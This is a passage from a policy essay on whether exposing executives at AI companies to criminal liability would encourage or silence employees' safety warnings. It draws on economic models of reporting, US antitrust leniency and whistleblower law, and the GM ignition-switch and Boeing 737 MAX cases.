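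Privilege did not protect him, because under American law it belongs to the company, and whoever controls the company can give it up. Alpha, another coal company, later bought Massey and, according to the blogger Galuszka, had to hand over evidence under a non-prosecution agreement. The vice-president's company could likewise give prosecutors the researcher's email in return for lighter treatment. Privilege also covers only communications with lawyers, not the facts themselves, so the researcher could still testify about what her tests showed.

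Keeping Ross's recommendations confidential may have done more harm before the explosion than it did to the trial. Ross expected Massey to share them with everyone at the company. Marra reports in *Ross Safety Recommendations Kept Confidential at Massey* that nobody told Ross whether the board or investors had heard them. Fewer people who could have pressed Blankenship knew what Ross had said. Prosecutors can still use a warning marked as privileged to convict an executive later, but the employee who gave it has fewer allies while there is still time to prevent harm.

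If the vice-president insists on talking in person, the researcher can send him a note afterwards confirming what she told him. That takes nerve, because he will see that she is keeping a record. He may also become more guarded with colleagues who never meant to use their emails against him.

Coal industry associations raised a related objection in Blankenship's appeal. They argued that if operators could go to prison for reckless disregard, they would avoid detailed oversight of safety. Wynn replied that closing one's eyes to a safety standard is itself reckless disregard, so an operator cannot escape liability by staying away. That answer works for offences that cover recklessness, but under Hide No Harm, which required actual knowledge, it would have worked only against an officer who was wilfully blind.

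### The risk to the person who writes it

An employee who creates evidence against her boss has reason to fear for her job, as Ross did. Massey did not fire him, but one case is weak evidence of what usually happens. The strength of the law against retaliation matters a great deal here.

Prosecutors pose a different kind of risk, since they also charged people below Blankenship. David Hughart, who ran a Massey division, pleaded guilty to conspiring to thwart inspectors and violate safety standards, and a judge sentenced him to 42 months, more than three times Blankenship's term. Blanchard had asked for more miners than he got, yet he testified that prosecutors had threatened to charge him unless he appeared before the grand jury, which he did with immunity. Ross, who wrote warnings and did not run a mine, was only a witness.

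A warning can also incriminate its sender if she then goes along with the decision. If the vice-president kept a suspended model running and the researcher went on using it, her email saying that the order covered the model would show that she knew too. To be safe, she would have to stop working on the model until someone with authority showed her that it was legal to continue, and few employees can easily stop work like that.

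### Warning about everything

If silence can get employees into trouble, they may protect themselves by reporting every doubt, until a vice-president has hundreds of warnings and cannot tell which matter. *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (2006), by the economist Előd Takáts, models how this can happen with banks that must report suspicious transactions to the government. Its introduction also mentions chief executives, who depend on specialists to tell them which problems are urgent.

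In his model, the bank can pay to check a transaction, which gives it an imperfect signal about whether the money is dirty. It then decides whether to file a report. The government sees only whether the bank filed one, and investigates reported transactions harder than others. It fines the bank if it finds laundering that the bank did not report, but never for reporting an innocent customer.

An invented example illustrates what happens as the fine rises. Suppose one transaction in ten is laundering and the bank's check is right nine times in ten. Then half of the transactions that look suspicious are laundering, compared with one in 82 of those that look clean. Suppose also that checking a transaction costs $20, filing a report costs $100, and the government has a 2% chance of uncovering unreported laundering.

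If the fine is below about $21,000, the bank saves money by not checking transactions. Between that amount and $410,000, it checks every transaction and reports the suspicious ones, which is what the government wants. Above $410,000, the expected cost of leaving a clean-looking transaction unreported (the fine times 1/82 times 1/50) is more than the $100 cost of a report, so the bank reports everything. Each reported transaction then has a one-in-ten chance of being laundering, which the government knew before it received any reports.

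Takáts shows that prosecutions then fall to the level they would be at with no reporting, and that society is worse off because the banks have paid for useless checks and paperwork. He recommends lower fines, or a fee for each report so that banks think before filing.

The evidence for the model is mixed. Takáts found that American fines and reports both rose steeply around 2000 while money-laundering prosecutions fell after 1999, and that regulators complained of "defensive filing". Many other things changed in those years, including the government's priorities after the September 11 attacks. Gara, Manaresi and colleagues (2019), in *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting*, compared Italian banks before and after official inspections. Inspected banks filed more reports, and the increase was not limited to low-quality ones. Inspections differ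 from heavier fines, but the result suggests that more pressure does not have to produce worse reports.

The model also fits AI companies imperfectly. In Takáts's model, the fine falls on the bank that fails to report, whereas under the leverage argument the executive who receives the report risks punishment. Staff would have a legal reason to warn about everything only if the law also punished them for keeping quiet, or if they thought it did. Employees can also explain in an email how serious a problem is, which banks in the model cannot do in their reports. And the fear of being called a troublemaker already discourages some employees from speaking up, somewhat as the model's reporting fee discourages banks from reporting.

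Receiving many minor warnings could still help an executive in court, because he can say that the important one was lost among them. Blankenship's lawyers argued something similar about the daily citation reports, which they said did not describe the specific condition behind each citation. They could not say that about Ross's memo, which explained in a few pages what he thought was causing the violations.

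## The case that it depends on who is exposed and who is protected

The silencing argument is mostly about what an employee risks by speaking up, and the leverage argument is mostly about what an executive risks by ignoring her. A law can change those two risks by different amounts. It can also affect two employees at the same company in opposite ways. A researcher whose old tests missed the pathogen flaw may keep quiet, while a colleague who joined last month sends the email. On the third view, nobody can predict how criminal exposure will affect candour without knowing whom prosecutors could charge and what happens to the person who reports.

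### A worked example

The researcher reports if preventing the harm is worth more to her than the combined expected costs of retaliation and of incriminating herself. The vice-president acts on her report if the expected punishment for ignoring it is greater than the cost of delay. An expected cost is the size of a loss multiplied by its probability. The numbers that follow are invented, and they put prices on things people don't normally price, such as prison.

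Suppose a delay would cost the vice-president a $100,000 bonus. If the law exposes him, launching after reading her email carries a one-in-20 chance of a conviction that he would pay $4 million to avoid. That risk costs him $200,000 on average, more than the bonus, so he delays. If the law does not expose him, he loses nothing by ignoring her, so he launches.

The researcher would give up $60,000 to have the flaw fixed before launch. She thinks she has a one-in-five chance of losing her job if she reports it, which would cost her $200,000, so the expected cost of retaliation is $40,000. If the law also exposes staff to criminal liability, her email adds one percentage point to her own chance of conviction, because she designed the earlier tests. She would pay $3 million to avoid a conviction, so the expected cost of incriminating herself is $30,000.

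| Who is exposed (invented numbers) | Value of reporting to her | Retaliation | Self-incrimination | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | $0, because he would ignore her | $40,000 | $0 | She is silent; he launches |
| Only the vice-president | $60,000 | $40,000 | $0 | She reports; he delays |
| Both | $60,000 | $40,000 | $30,000 | She is silent; he launches without knowing |
| Both, with immunity for her | $60,000 | $40,000 | $0 | She reports; he delays |

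When nobody is criminally exposed, the employee doesn't send the email because it would achieve nothing. When only the vice-president is exposed, he would act on her warning, so she sends it. When she is exposed too, he would still act on it, but she stays silent if incriminating herself would cost her more than $20,000, which corresponds to an extra two-thirds of a percentage point on her chance of conviction. Her new colleague had no part in the old tests and wouldn't incriminate himself, so he reports under the same law.

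She would send the email even without immunity if the law guaranteed her half of what she would lose by being fired, because retaliation would then cost her $20,000 on average. Immunity from prosecution does not protect her job, so if her chance of losing it rose above 30%, she would stay silent even with immunity.

That could easily happen, because the law gives the vice-president a reason to frighten her. With no exposure, the email costs him nothing. With exposure, it costs him the $100,000 bonus but spares him the one-in-1,000 chance of conviction he would face by launching in ignorance, an expected cost of $4,000. He is therefore $96,000 better off if she never writes. A law that exposes only him to prosecution can still stop her from writing if he responds by making retaliation more likely.

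A harsher penalty has limited effect. Below $2 million, the threat is too small to make him delay, so her email would achieve nothing and she does not send it. Above $2 million he delays, and doubling the penalty from $4 million to $8 million does not change his decision and barely changes his wish to avoid the email. Doubling the penalty would matter more to her if it also applied to staff, because her expected cost of self-incrimination would double.

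Nobody knows the real values, and an employee who fears prison may not multiply a small chance by a large loss. She may decide that any chance of prison is too much. In that case, even slight exposure would silence her, and only a promise she fully trusted would help.

### Making it cheaper to find out

Immunity works in the example because speaking no longer leaves the researcher worse off than keeping quiet. Arlen and Kraakman apply the same idea to whole companies. In their example, monitoring its employees raised a company's expected fines from $10 million to $15 million. They assume that monitoring costs half as much as one $10 million fine. If the law excuses any company that monitored properly, the company will choose to monitor, because monitoring costs $5 million and not monitoring costs $10 million in expected fines.

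But they recommend reducing the fine for such companies rather than waiving it. A company that pays nothing for its employees' crimes will do too much risky business and neglect forms of prevention that courts find hard to judge, such as bonuses that don't reward rule-breaking. In the example, a company that monitors expects 1.5 detected offences, so a reduced fine of $3 million per offence brings its total cost to $9.5 million, and it still monitors. At $3.4 million per offence, the total is $10.1 million and it stops. The discount therefore has to be about two-thirds to persuade the company to monitor.

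Courts also have to be able to recognise proper monitoring, which is hard when an industry has no settled method, as with tests for dangerous abilities in AI models. Arlen and Kraakman accept this difficulty but argue that even a badly specified duty produces some monitoring, whereas a fine that is the same however much a firm monitors may produce none.

They also point out that employees often can't tell whether their company will keep its promises to investigate and report. If the company loses its discount when it breaks those promises, employees have more reason to believe it will keep them. The researcher has a similar problem with a promise that nobody will suffer for raising a concern. She might trust it more if the company would lose its lighter treatment for breaking it.

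All of this concerns the company's incentives. Arlen and Kraakman left rules aimed at individuals, such as liability for supervisors and bounties for employees who report, to a separate paper. A discount for the company may not make the vice-president more willing to read the email, since the company could earn the discount by reporting him.

### Threats that depend on a report

The threat of retaliation can stop people from reporting misconduct. *Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing* (Chassang and Padró i Miquel, 2019) models an overseer who relies on a potential whistleblower to decide when to step in against someone who may be misbehaving. The suspected wrongdoer can threaten to retaliate against the whistleblower if the overseer steps in. In the model, an overseer who responds too readily to reports ends up receiving none.

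Suppose the chief executive orders a retest of a model whenever the researcher complains to her, and only then. The vice-president can threaten to end the researcher's career if there is a retest. If the researcher believes him, she says nothing and there is no retest. He never has to carry out the threat, so he loses nothing by making it, and the chief executive takes the researcher's silence as good news.

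If the chief executive also orders retests of one launch in five at random, a retest no longer shows that the researcher complained. To keep the threat believable, the vice-president would have to punish her after random retests too, each time losing a useful scientist and risking a lawsuit. If he is unwilling to do that, she can complain more safely. The outside assessors in the July FRONTIER bill might protect staff in a similar way, because a finding that reached the government could have come from the assessors' own work.

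The protection from random retests conflicts with the leverage argument. The dated email that gives the researcher leverage also shows the vice-president whom to blame. Retests hide her only if she bypasses him, and then there may be no record that she warned him. She could do both, but then the retests would no longer hide her.

A harsher penalty can also make reports less informative. *Strategic Abuse and Accuser Credibility* (Pei and Strulovici, 2019) models a potential abuser and several potential victims, each of whom can accuse him. If conviction would hurt him far more than the abuse benefits him, he avoids wronging several people at once, because several accusations would convict him. A person he has wronged can then guess that the others have nothing to report, so she hesitates to accuse him alone. Each person's decision then depends on what she expects the others to do, so accusations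 become weak evidence of what happened, and abuse becomes common. One remedy in the model is to lower the punishment.

*Crime Aggregation, Deterrence, and Witness Credibility* (Pei and Strulovici, 2020), a later version with explicit retaliation, traces the problem to severe punishment combined with a court that adds up the accusations to decide whether the defendant committed at least one offence, without specifying which. Both versions suit cases where the court has little besides people's word. They would fit a claim that the vice-president had privately pressed several teams to soften their results better than they fit the pathogen finding, which another scientist could check by rerunning the test.

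### Antitrust leniency

American cartel enforcement is the closest working example of heavy personal exposure combined with protection for those who come forward. A cartel is a group of competitors that secretly fixes prices or rigs bids. The people who know about a cartel have usually taken part in it, so they face a much worse version of the researcher's problem. The Justice Department's Antitrust Division typically seeks prison for those it convicts. *Criminal Enforcement*, a chapter of the department's manual for prosecutors, describes criminal sanctions on individuals as "the single most effective deterrent" to these offences.

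Since 1993, the Division has also let a company escape charges by confessing first. A company that comes forward before an investigation begins, and before the Division has heard about the cartel from anyone else, gets immunity if it reports promptly once it discovers the crime, cooperates fully, tries to repay the victims and improves its compliance program. It also must not have coerced others into the cartel or clearly been its leader. The Division then will not charge the company's current directors, officers and employees who cooperate.

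Applying quickly matters because only one applicant can hold the place at the front of the line, which the Division calls a marker. A company can still qualify after an investigation has begun if the Division lacks enough evidence to convict it, but the Division then has discretion over whether to protect its employees. Outside the leniency program, the Division protects individuals in a corporate settlement only in extraordinary circumstances.

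The Department of Justice's *Leniency Policy for Individuals* added a way for people to seek leniency from the Antitrust Division separately from their employer. A sales manager who has fixed prices can therefore confess before his employer does, and his employer knows it. He also has a reason to tell the company's lawyers early, because if the company confesses first and cooperates, its immunity normally covers him too. Criminal exposure could encourage upward reporting in this way, but only if employees trust the company to take what it learns to prosecutors quickly.

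The program's effect is hard to measure because nobody can count undiscovered cartels. If the authorities catch more cartels one year, the cause may be better enforcement or more cartels. Miller (2009), in *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement*, dealt with this by modelling how discoveries should change over time. A policy that improves detection should increase discoveries at first. If it also deters companies from forming cartels, discoveries should later fall because there are fewer left to find. Miller tested this against every American cartel indictment and similar charging document over 20 years and found a pattern consistent with both better detection and more deterrence.

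There is weaker evidence that the European Commission's 1996 leniency program made collusion harder. This might be because the Commission cannot send anyone to prison. But the program also offered less certain immunity, so the comparison can't show which difference mattered.

Miller's result supports the claim that insiders will reveal secrets that could convict them if the law protects them for doing so. It is weaker evidence about the researcher's email. Leniency draws confessions to the government after a crime has begun, partly because conspirators fear that someone else will confess first. A safety researcher who warns her own boss before a launch isn't competing to report first, and she may not think anyone has committed a crime.

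The program also depends on people trusting its terms. In *Deputy Assistant Attorney General Richard Powers Delivers Remarks*, Powers lists three "cornerstones" of leniency: severe sanctions, fear of detection, and transparent and predictable enforcement. According to an article on the legal news site JD Supra, the Division revised its policy in April 2022 after several years in which fewer companies had come forward. In *Disconnect Between DOJ Antitrust Division Prosecutors and Criminal Antitrust Bar*, the defence lawyers Hellings, Shulak and Tween (2023) argue that changes at the Division have reduced trust and changed the advice that lawyers give. Their complaints include the duty to report "promptly", a requirement to make secret recordings with one participant's consent, and the treatment of employees whose companies apply late. Defence lawyers have an interest in better terms for their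 clients, and the decline in companies coming forward began before the 2022 revision. Still, the recording requirement could itself discourage candour, since an employee may say less to a colleague who might be recording the conversation for prosecutors.

Leniency protects an employee from prosecution, but it doesn't protect his job. In 2011 GAO, the audit office of Congress, interviewed 21 antitrust lawyers and other specialists, who widely supported protection against retaliation. They were divided over cash rewards, which nine thought could help detect and deter cartels and 11 thought could hinder enforcement. (The Justice Department began offering rewards in 2025 and has since paid its first, of $1 million, as Morgan Lewis' *DOJ Pays First Whistleblower Award Under Antitrust Whistleblower Rewards Program* (2026) reports.)

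Since December 2020, the U.S. Congress' *Criminal Antitrust Anti-Retaliation Act of 2019* (2020) has forbidden employers to dismiss, demote, threaten or harass a worker for reporting what she reasonably believes is a criminal antitrust violation. Unlike the Hide No Harm bill, it clearly covers a report to the worker's own supervisor, or to anyone at the company with authority to investigate. It also protects contractors. A worker who suffers retaliation has 180 days to complain to the Secretary of Labor, and can go to court if there is no final decision within 180 days of the complaint. She can win her job back, with back pay, interest and legal costs.

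The Act denies protection only to people who "planned and initiated" a violation or an obstruction of the investigation, so it still protects a junior employee who reports price-fixing she went along with on someone else's orders. Many employees who know about a fault have gone along with it in the same way, and a rule that protected only the blameless would not cover them.

An equivalent for AI would need to give the researcher immunity for her part in a flaw and protect her job if she reports it to her boss. The cartel rules would fit her case awkwardly because they require a crime. She may have made a reasonable mistake in her earlier tests, and the vice-president might break no criminal law by launching. She would need protection for reporting a danger, whether or not it amounted to an offence.

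### Where the three positions disagree

The worked example can produce silence or candour depending on the numbers, so it can't settle the disagreement. Evidence from other industries can narrow the range of realistic numbers by answering five questions:

- Did bosses in past disasters lack information, or did they lack a motive to act on it? If they knew and went ahead, personal exposure might have changed their decisions. If the warnings never reached them, exposure could have made the gap worse.
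- Whom do prosecutors charge? The leverage argument needs them to reach the people who make the decisions. If they mostly charge engineers and middle managers, the employees with the best information carry the greatest risk.
- When investigators set out to find guilty individuals, do employees stop talking, and do they stop talking to their bosses or only to the government?
- Does punishing honest mistakes reduce the number of reports? Aviation and medicine have tried the alternative, known as just culture, which spares people who report honest mistakes but still punishes recklessness and concealment.
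- Do legal protections for people who report work in practice, including protected hotlines and cash awards? A right to reinstatement may not reassure a researcher who expects to spend years in court before she gets her job back.

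## Whether executives were not told or did not act: the GM ignition switch and the Boeing 737 MAX

General Motors (GM) fitted a faulty ignition switch to its small cars for years while different employees each knew part of the problem. Boeing sold the 737 MAX with flight-control software that could push the nose down if one sensor failed, and some employees had raised doubts about parts of the project. Prosecutors later charged both companies, but few people at either had much reason to expect prison when they made the key decisions. The cases therefore show how companies lose or override warnings without that threat.

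### The ignition switch at GM

The ignition switch was supposed to hold the key firmly in the "run" position. In the Chevrolet Cobalt, the Saturn Ion and similar cars, the key turned so easily that a pothole or a knock from the driver's knee could move it to "accessory". The engine then stalled, the power steering and power brakes stopped working, and the airbags would not inflate in a crash. A GM-financed compensation fund later accepted claims for 124 deaths.

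GM began recalling the cars in February 2014, and its board hired Anton Valukas, a former federal prosecutor, to find out why the recall had taken so long. Valukas's *Report to Board of Directors of General Motors Company* (2014) follows the problem through more than a decade of tests, committees and lawsuits. His team interviewed over 230 witnesses.

Ray DeGiorgio, the engineer in charge of the switch, was the first to learn of the problem. In January 2002 the supplier, Delphi, tested the part, and every set of samples fell below the turning force DeGiorgio had specified, according to Fortune (2014). He approved it anyway. Valukas found no evidence that anyone else at GM knew it was below specification. In 2004 another engineer asked DeGiorgio whether the switch met the requirement. Automotive News Europe's *Blame for switch from hell falls heavily on one GM engineer* (2014) reports that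 he started two emails in reply and sent neither. He told investigators he had not realised that the weak switch was a safety risk.

Reports of the symptoms spread more widely. Test drivers complained of sudden shutdowns in 1999 and 2002, according to Jennings (2016), a study of GM's safety culture. Joseph Taylor, the Cobalt program's quality manager, had a car stall while he was driving but did not treat it as a safety problem (Electronic Design, *Report details engineering's role in GM Cobalt switch defect*). In February 2005 GM sent dealers a notice that explained the cause, used the word "stall", and suggested that customers take unnecessary items off their key rings.

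Engineers then took possible fixes to two committees. The presentation of 1 March 2005 listed two "Best Solutions", neither of which improved the switch itself. GM staff rejected a redesign because of the cost of new tooling and the price per part, and concluded that there was "no acceptable business case". In his testimony to a Senate subcommittee, *Examining Accountability and Corporate Culture in Wake of the GM Recalls* (2014), Valukas said that the engineers knew about the stalls but did not understand that turning the key to "accessory" also disabled the airbags. They had classified the fault as a customer convenience issue, and GM allowed cost to be considered in deciding whether to fix such issues.

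At least one employee saw it differently. In 2005, after a car cut out at 45 miles an hour when it hit a pothole, the employee emailed several engineers and managers who worked on the cars: "I think this is a serious safety problem". The email suggested a "big recall". GM did not order one, and at the end of the year it sent dealers another bulletin instead.

DeGiorgio fixed the switch in 2006 by approving a stronger version, but he kept the same part number. This made the earlier fault harder to find, because GM's records appeared to show the same switch in old and new cars. In 2007 John Sprague, an engineer who worked with GM's lawyers, noticed that airbags were failing in Cobalts and suspected the ignition. He also noticed that the failures stopped in later cars and wondered whether someone had changed the part. According to MPR News' *Engineer's 'switch from hell' began GM recall woes*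 (2014), DeGiorgio denied making a change when asked in 2009 and again later under oath.

A police report on a fatal crash had already linked the ignition switch to the airbags. GM had an electronic copy in its files in 2007, but none of the engineers investigating the problem reported seeing it until 2014. GM's lawyers had their own crash cases. By 2011 outside lawyers were warning the company that a jury might award punitive damages because it had done nothing for so long, but the legal department kept settling cases one at a time. Only settlements above $5 million needed the approval of the general counsel, Michael Millikin, and the lawyers below him did not tell him about the pattern. Valukas's criticisms included the failure to raise safety issues with more senior lawyers, according to ACC Docket, a magazine for company lawyers.

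In 2013 an expert working for the family of a woman who had died in a Cobalt took two switches apart and compared them, which GM had not done in years of investigation. Even then, GM took another ten months to recall the cars.

Mary Barra, who became chief executive in January 2014, has consistently said that she learned of the problem only in December 2013 or January 2014. According to *GM board launches formal probe after recall debacle* (Huddleston, 2014), an anonymous source told the Wall Street Journal that the board had never received internal reports about the switches. If both accounts are right, the company's leaders decided on a recall within about two months of learning of the problem. This suggests that they had lacked information more than a motive to act, though by then the family's lawsuit had exposed the changed part and they could hardly have kept it quiet.

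Center for Auto Safety's *CAS Letter to GM Investigator Anton Valukas re* (2014) disputed this account. It argued that Valukas had omitted evidence that top management considered stalling a safety defect, and that his report amounted to a corporate defence against criminal charges. His firm also had a history of working for GM. Later that year, emails emerged showing that GM had ordered half a million replacement switches from Delphi in December 2013, nearly two months before it told regulators. The emails were between Delphi and mid-level GM employees, so they do not show whether Barra or other top executives knew, as Insurance Journal (2014) noted. At a House hearing, Representative Diana DeGette pointed out that at least one executive working on the switch had reported directly to Barra in an earlier job (House Energy and Commerce Committee, *The GM Ignition Switch Recall*, 2016). She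 thought it alarming, not exonerating, that the leadership might not have known.

### Why GM staff said so little

GM employees had names for some ways of avoiding responsibility. In the "GM nod", everyone at a meeting agreed to a plan, left the room and did nothing. In the "GM salute", people crossed their arms and pointed outward at others. According to Atlanta Black Star's *General Motors Inquiry Cites Years of Negligence Regarding Fatal Defect*, Valukas wrote that the switch had passed through "an astonishing number of committees", and that he could not work out who made the decisions. An employee with a warning would therefore have had trouble finding the person responsible.

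Some staff took no notes at safety meetings because they believed that GM's lawyers did not want notes. Valukas could not trace this belief to an instruction. In 2008 GM also trained staff in how to write about safety and gave them a list of words to avoid, which included "safety" and "serious" as well as "deathtrap", "Hindenburg" and "Kevorkianesque" (CNNMoney, 2014). According to Design Engineering's *The 68 words GM engineers shouldn't use*, the trainers warned that "defect" could count as a legal admission and suggested "does not perform to design" instead. On one slide, they suggested that staff consider how they would feel if a newspaper reported what they had written.

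Some of the advice was sensible, since an engineer who records how many seconds a windshield wiper ran before it stopped tells colleagues more than one who calls the failure a disaster. But a manager skimming dozens of reports needs to know which one describes a danger, and the approved vocabulary made that harder to tell. The training came three years after the committees had rejected a redesign, so it can't explain that decision, but it may help explain the slow investigation that followed.

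Civil damages in fuel-tank fire cases were enough to make GM nervous about what its staff put on paper, though none of the cases threatened any manager with prison. In 1973 a junior GM engineer, Edward Ivey, calculated that deaths from fuel-tank fires cost the company about $2.40 a car. An in-house lawyer who found the memo in 1981 wrote that GM would never want the plaintiffs in a fire case to learn who Ivey was. Both documents still came out in court. In 1999 a Los Angeles jury awarded six people burned in a Chevrolet Malibu some $4.9 billion, which the courts later cut to about $1.2 billion.

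The experience of employees who spoke up could discourage others. Courtland Kelley, a GM safety inspector, complained about dangerous faults and sued the company in 2003, saying it had been too slow to deal with them. He lost, and his career stalled. According to Corporations and Health Watch's *GM Recalls* (2014), which summarises a Bloomberg Businessweek investigation, other workers saw that pointing out safety flaws could derail a career. Steven Oakley, who took over one of Kelley's jobs and worked on the Cobalt's dealer notices, told Valukas's investigators that he was reluctant to push hard on safety because he thought Kelley had lost the job for doing so. Oakley also explained that GM generally kept the word "stall" out of its service bulletins because it might suggest that the company should recall the cars. The bulletin GM sent dealers in December 2005 did not include the word.

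Of the people in the case who held back, Oakley came closest to explaining his silence directly. He said he was afraid for his job, and he did not mention prosecutors.

### GM's settlement and Speak Up for Safety

The regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, fined GM $35 million in May 2014 for failing to report the defect within five working days of identifying it (NHTSA, 2014). In September 2015 prosecutors charged the company with hiding the defect from the regulator and misleading customers, but agreed to drop the charges if it met set terms, an arrangement called a deferred prosecution agreement. GM paid $900 million and worked under an independent monitor for three years, after which a judge dismissed the case (Autoblog, 2019). Prosecutors did not charge any individual. Barra had already dismissed 15 people, eight of them executives.

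In April 2014 GM launched Speak Up for Safety, which lets employees, dealers, suppliers and customers report possible vehicle faults by phone, app, email or website. A safety team sends each report to the right department and escalates it if necessary. GM also considers commitment to safety when it assesses employees' performance. GM's *Speak Up For Safety* describes the number of employee submissions as a measure of how engaged staff are with safety.

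That number would be weak evidence of whether the program solved the original problem. Reports may increase because people feel safer reporting, because the cars have more faults, or because the company has put up posters. The Cobalt's stalls had already generated many reports. Lean Blog's *GM's Speak Up for Safety Program* (2014) made this criticism as soon as the program began, arguing that employees had flagged the switch for more than a decade and leaders had not listened. A better measure would be how many reports changed a design or led to a recall, and how long that took.

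It would also matter whether employees thought the policy protected them. Jennings criticised GM's 2015 code of conduct because its examples of reportable misconduct included theft and harassment but not unsafe product designs, and its promise of non-retaliation did not clearly cover someone who questioned a design. In a separate passage, GM did urge staff to raise vehicle safety concerns. Neither passage described what happened to employees who did so, which Oakley would have wanted to know.

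### MCAS and the Boeing 737 MAX

Two 737 MAX airliners crashed, Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, software called MCAS (the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System) repeatedly pushed the nose down because a faulty sensor indicated that the nose was too high. The plane has two of these sensors, which measure the angle between the wings and the oncoming air. Boeing designed MCAS to use only one at a time, contrary to long-standing engineering practice and a federal requirement, according to a fact sheet from the House Transportation Committee (2020).

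The House Transportation Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) presents the findings of an 18-month investigation by the committee's Democratic staff into how this happened. It drew on about 600,000 pages of records, two dozen official interviews and information from whistleblowers. Republicans on the committee called the work partisan, according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*, but the chronology comes largely from Boeing's own documents.

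Boeing added MCAS because the plane's larger engines changed how it handled in steep, high-speed turns. The first version activated only with both a high nose angle and strong turning forces. In 2016, after flight tests, engineers extended it to low speeds. They removed the turning-force requirement and let the software move the plane's tail surface about four times as far with each activation, which could happen repeatedly.

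Michael Teal, the chief project engineer, approved the new version. He later told committee staff that he had not known that it relied on one sensor or that it could activate repeatedly. Boeing looks like GM here, in that a person with the power to stop a design did not know the facts that made it dangerous, but people working for Teal did know some of those facts. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would react to an unwanted MCAS activation in about four seconds, but in 2012 a Boeing test pilot in a simulator had taken more than ten seconds and had judged the result catastrophic. In late 2015 an engineer asked in an email whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor, and colleagues treated the design as acceptable.

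Several of the people who knew about the ten-second result were authorized representatives, Boeing employees whom the FAA allows to approve safety work on its behalf. They did not tell the FAA. At a 2013 meeting, Boeing staff noted that the FAA might require more certification work and pilot training if they described MCAS as a new function, so they planned to present it as an extension of an older system. Boeing had a financial reason to avoid extra training because it had promised Southwest Airlines $1 million off each plane if pilots needed time in a simulator.

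Even the man responsible for pilot manuals may not have had the full picture. Mark Forkner, the chief technical pilot, asked the FAA to leave MCAS out of the manual on the day Boeing's managers approved the expanded version, and his messages suggest that he learned months later that it worked at low speeds. (A jury later acquitted him of fraud.)

Boeing surveyed its authorized representatives in November 2016, while they were working on the MAX. Of those who responded, 39% said they had perceived potential "undue pressure", and 29% worried about what would happen if they reported it. A whistleblower gave the results to the committee. The survey is weak evidence about MCAS itself, because it covered several aircraft programs and "potential" pressure is vague. But it shows that Boeing had learned, two years before the first crash, that some respondents were nervous about using the channel meant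 to protect their independence.

### Two warnings that managers received

Some warnings at Boeing went to people who understood them and could have acted. Curtis Ewbank, an engineer who worked on the MAX's flight deck, had supported adding synthetic airspeed, a system that calculates a plane's speed from other data and can help detect faulty sensors. Boeing already used something similar on its 787. According to the internal ethics complaint Ewbank filed in 2019, managers rejected the idea because of its cost and the extra pilot training it might require.

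Ewbank wrote his complaint after the crashes, when everyone knew what had gone wrong, and he acknowledged that he could not be certain the system would have prevented them. He also wrote that he feared retaliation for complaining. His account is still useful because it describes managers who knew about the option and its cost and rejected it, rather than managers who lacked information.

Ed Pierson, a senior manager at the factory in Renton, Washington, where Boeing built the 737, took his warnings higher. In June 2018 he emailed the program's general manager, Scott Campbell, that tired workers and late parts were causing quality problems, and recommended halting production. He wrote that "all my internal warning bells are going off". Pierson says he told Campbell at a meeting the next month that the military would stop work over concerns like these, and Campbell replied that the military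 was not a profit-making organisation. Boeing kept the line running, and Pierson retired.

After the Lion Air crash, Pierson wrote to the chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, and then, in February 2019, to the board. Boeing's lawyers spoke to him. Production continued, and the Ethiopian plane crashed three weeks after his letter to the board. Pierson described these events to the House committee in December 2019.

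Pierson's warnings were about the factory, while the crashes stemmed mainly from software. Boeing rejected any link between the factory and the crashes. Ethiopian investigators later blamed a production fault for the failed sensor on the second plane, but American investigators thought a bird had probably hit it. Pierson may therefore have been warning about a different danger from the one that killed people. His case shows that an employee can write plainly to a program manager, a chief executive and a board and still not get the decision he wants.

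### Boeing's Speak Up channel

After the crashes, Boeing set up a confidential reporting system called Speak Up, and Congress ordered an expert review of the safety culture at companies that do safety work on the FAA's behalf. The panel's February 2024 report drew on seven surveys, more than 250 interviews and over 4,000 pages of Boeing documents. It found a "disconnect" between senior management and other employees on safety culture. Some interviewed employees doubted that Boeing's reporting systems would keep communication open and protect them from retaliation. Boeing had changed how it managed its authorized representatives, which made interference less likely. But the panel thought managers could still retaliate through salary decisions and the rankings that determine who is laid off first.

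In January 2024, shortly before the panel finished its work, a plug covering an unused door opening blew off an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight. That spring Boeing said that employee reports through Speak Up since January were up more than 500% on the same months of 2023, and called this progress towards a culture without fear of retaliation.

Boeing workers would probably not have sent so many reports if they had believed nobody would read them. But the company was also urging staff to report, journalists were writing about Boeing every day, and employees had just seen what a missed fault could do. Without the number of reports or an account of what Boeing did about them, the percentage rise shows only that more people used the system. Still, the increase suggests that a company can quickly get many more reports without Congress first exposing its executives to a new prison term.

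### What a threat of prison might have added

Both companies operated under laws that could send people to prison, at least on paper. Since 2000 American law had allowed up to 15 years for deliberately misleading the car safety regulator about a defect that had killed or seriously injured people. But it did not punish the decision to sell a defective car, and when prosecutors settled with GM they charged no one. At Boeing, prosecutors charged one person, Forkner, and no executive. (The company itself settled.)

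GM and Boeing employees withheld or softened bad news in these conditions, so fear of jail was probably not the main reason. Their other reasons included having approved the part themselves, knowing that a predecessor had lost his job, and needing to meet a launch schedule. In several instances, employees had no motive and had misunderstood how the car worked.

Still, the silencing argument is about people like DeGiorgio. Like the AI researcher whose earlier tests missed the pathogen flaw, he would have had to admit his own mistake to warn anyone. Making more engineers liable to prosecution would have given him another reason not to finish those emails. Fear of lawsuits and recalls had already led GM engineers to avoid notes and alarming words, and it is reasonable to expect that the threat of prison would have a similar effect, perhaps a stronger one.

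The leverage argument fits the Boeing managers better. Campbell had Pierson's email and, by Pierson's account, weighed it against production. If he had thought he could personally go to prison for ignoring a safety warning, he would have had more reason to stop the line, or at least to bring in someone independent to check. The table lists guesses about what the threat of prison might have changed at each point.

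| Where the warning stopped | Reason | What exposing executives to prison might have changed |
|---|---|---|
| DeGiorgio, from 2002 | He had approved the switch himself | Little, or more secrecy if engineers were exposed too |
| GM's committees, 2005 | They did not connect stalling with the airbags | Little, unless executives had ordered a wider safety review |
| GM's lawyers, 2011 to 2013 | They settled cases one by one | An earlier report to the general counsel, or fewer written warnings |
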